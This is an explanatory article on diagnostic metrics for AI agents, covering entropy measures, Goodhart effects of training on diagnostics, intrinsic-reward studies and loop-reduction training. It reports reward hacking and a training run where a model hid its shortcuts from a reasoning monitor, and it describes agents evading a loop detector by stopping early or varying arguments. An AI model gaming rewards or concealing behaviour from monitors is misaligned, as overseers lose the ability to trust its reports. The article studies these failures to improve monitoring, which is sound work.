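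Suppose an agent does the same task eight times, using four different sequences of steps twice each and always reaching the same answer. Its trajectory entropy is 2 bits and its outcome entropy is zero. Arigbabu considers moderate variety in method with stable results desirable, provided the success rate is high and the cost is under control. The requirement for a high success rate is essential because an agent that always fails in the same way also has an outcome entropy of zero.

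The measurements are meant to show when behaviour has changed, so that someone can read the logs and find out why. For example, an agent that uses a search tool for 90% of its calls and runs code for the other 10% has a tool entropy of 0.47 bits. If it starts to use the two equally often, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The agent may have become indecisive, or users may have started asking questions that require calculation. Arigbabu suggests an alert for such a rise in a group of tasks that normally need only one tool.

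The evidence so far shows that the software can calculate these quantities, but it doesn't show that its alerts find real problems. Arigbabu first used 72 artificial runs with known patterns. Agents with no tools and agents with only a search tool both had a tool entropy of zero, although the first group had a success rate of 39 percent and the second 72 percent. The other test used six real runs, in which two agents built with different software each wrote three study plans. Both agents had an action entropy of 2.32 bits, a tool entropy of 2 bits and a trajectory entropy of zero.

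Those values were identical because the log's format reduced every run to the same five planning steps, giving an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32. Arigbabu points out that the match is not evidence that the agents behaved identically. They could differ considerably within each step without changing the entropies. Before setting an alert, an engineer should therefore check that the log records the kind of behaviour the alert is supposed to detect.

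### When a diagnostic becomes a training target

Once training rewards an agent for scoring well on a diagnostic metric, the agent may learn to score well without behaving better, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. The score is then no longer independent evidence of competence, though training on it may still be useful.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues studied how such rewards change behaviour. One of their three intrinsic rewards was for states the agent had seldom visited, another was for policy entropy, and the third, ICM, was a form of curiosity. For comparison, they also trained agents without any intrinsic reward, using mostly games that those agents could learn. They then measured policy divergence,

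(1/N) Σ |S(c) − S′(c)|,

where S(c) and S′(c) are the numbers of steps that two agents spent in cell c, and N is the total number of steps each agent took. It is 0 if both agents spent equal time in every cell, and 2 if they never used the same cell. The table compares agents with each intrinsic reward to agents without one.

| Intrinsic reward | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
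|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely visited states | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Policy entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Curiosity (ICM) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

A large divergence could mean better or worse behaviour. In the empty room, agents rewarded for policy entropy learned a nearly perfect route to the goal, whereas agents without an intrinsic reward sometimes took slower routes. In the two-door game, where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, agents rewarded for policy entropy moved efficiently towards the red door but seemed to ignore the blue one. In the four rooms, all three intrinsic rewards lowered the average game reward, apparently because the agents kept exploring instead of heading for the goal.

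Agents also learned the game with two doors more reliably when given either the reward for rare states or the curiosity reward. All ten runs succeeded with each, compared with eight of ten without an intrinsic reward. In a larger version of the key game, agents succeeded only with the reward for rare states, in four of ten runs.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also tested a correction called generalized reward matching, which in theory leaves the best possible policy unchanged. In the empty room, adding it to the reward for rare states increased the divergence from 0.42 to 0.79. This is consistent with the theory, because agents may not reach the best policy in limited training. Two agents trained in the same way would also diverge somewhat. The study does not report how much, so the smaller values in the table are hard to interpret.

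A diagnostic can become misleading even if nobody intended to train on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

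Monitoring only the reasoning would have shown an improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, from 100 to 126 for example, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

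DeLoop shows that training on a diagnostic can also work, since it made loops much rarer without lowering success on its main test. One likely reason is that its signal comes from what the agent does and what the environment returns, so an agent cannot remove an exact repeat from the log by describing it differently. The rejected actions in DeLoop's training data also matter. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the preferred actions, its loop rate was still 37.7 percent and its success rate fell from 25.1 to 21.3 percent.

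On other tasks, fewer loops did not always mean better performance. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B on additional examples from several environments. On 830 web-research questions, its loop rate fell from 22.4 to 1.2 percent with no loss of accuracy. In two other environments, success fell slightly along with loops. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, loops fell from 73.7 to 40.9 percent and success from 7.0 to 5.8 percent. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, loops fell from 96.5 to 83.5 percent and success from 3.5 to 1.5 percent.

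Developers who train an agent using a loop detector should keep task success, step count and the number of near-duplicate calls out of the training signal. They can then use these measures to check whether the agent is evading the detector by stopping early or by changing an argument slightly in each call.
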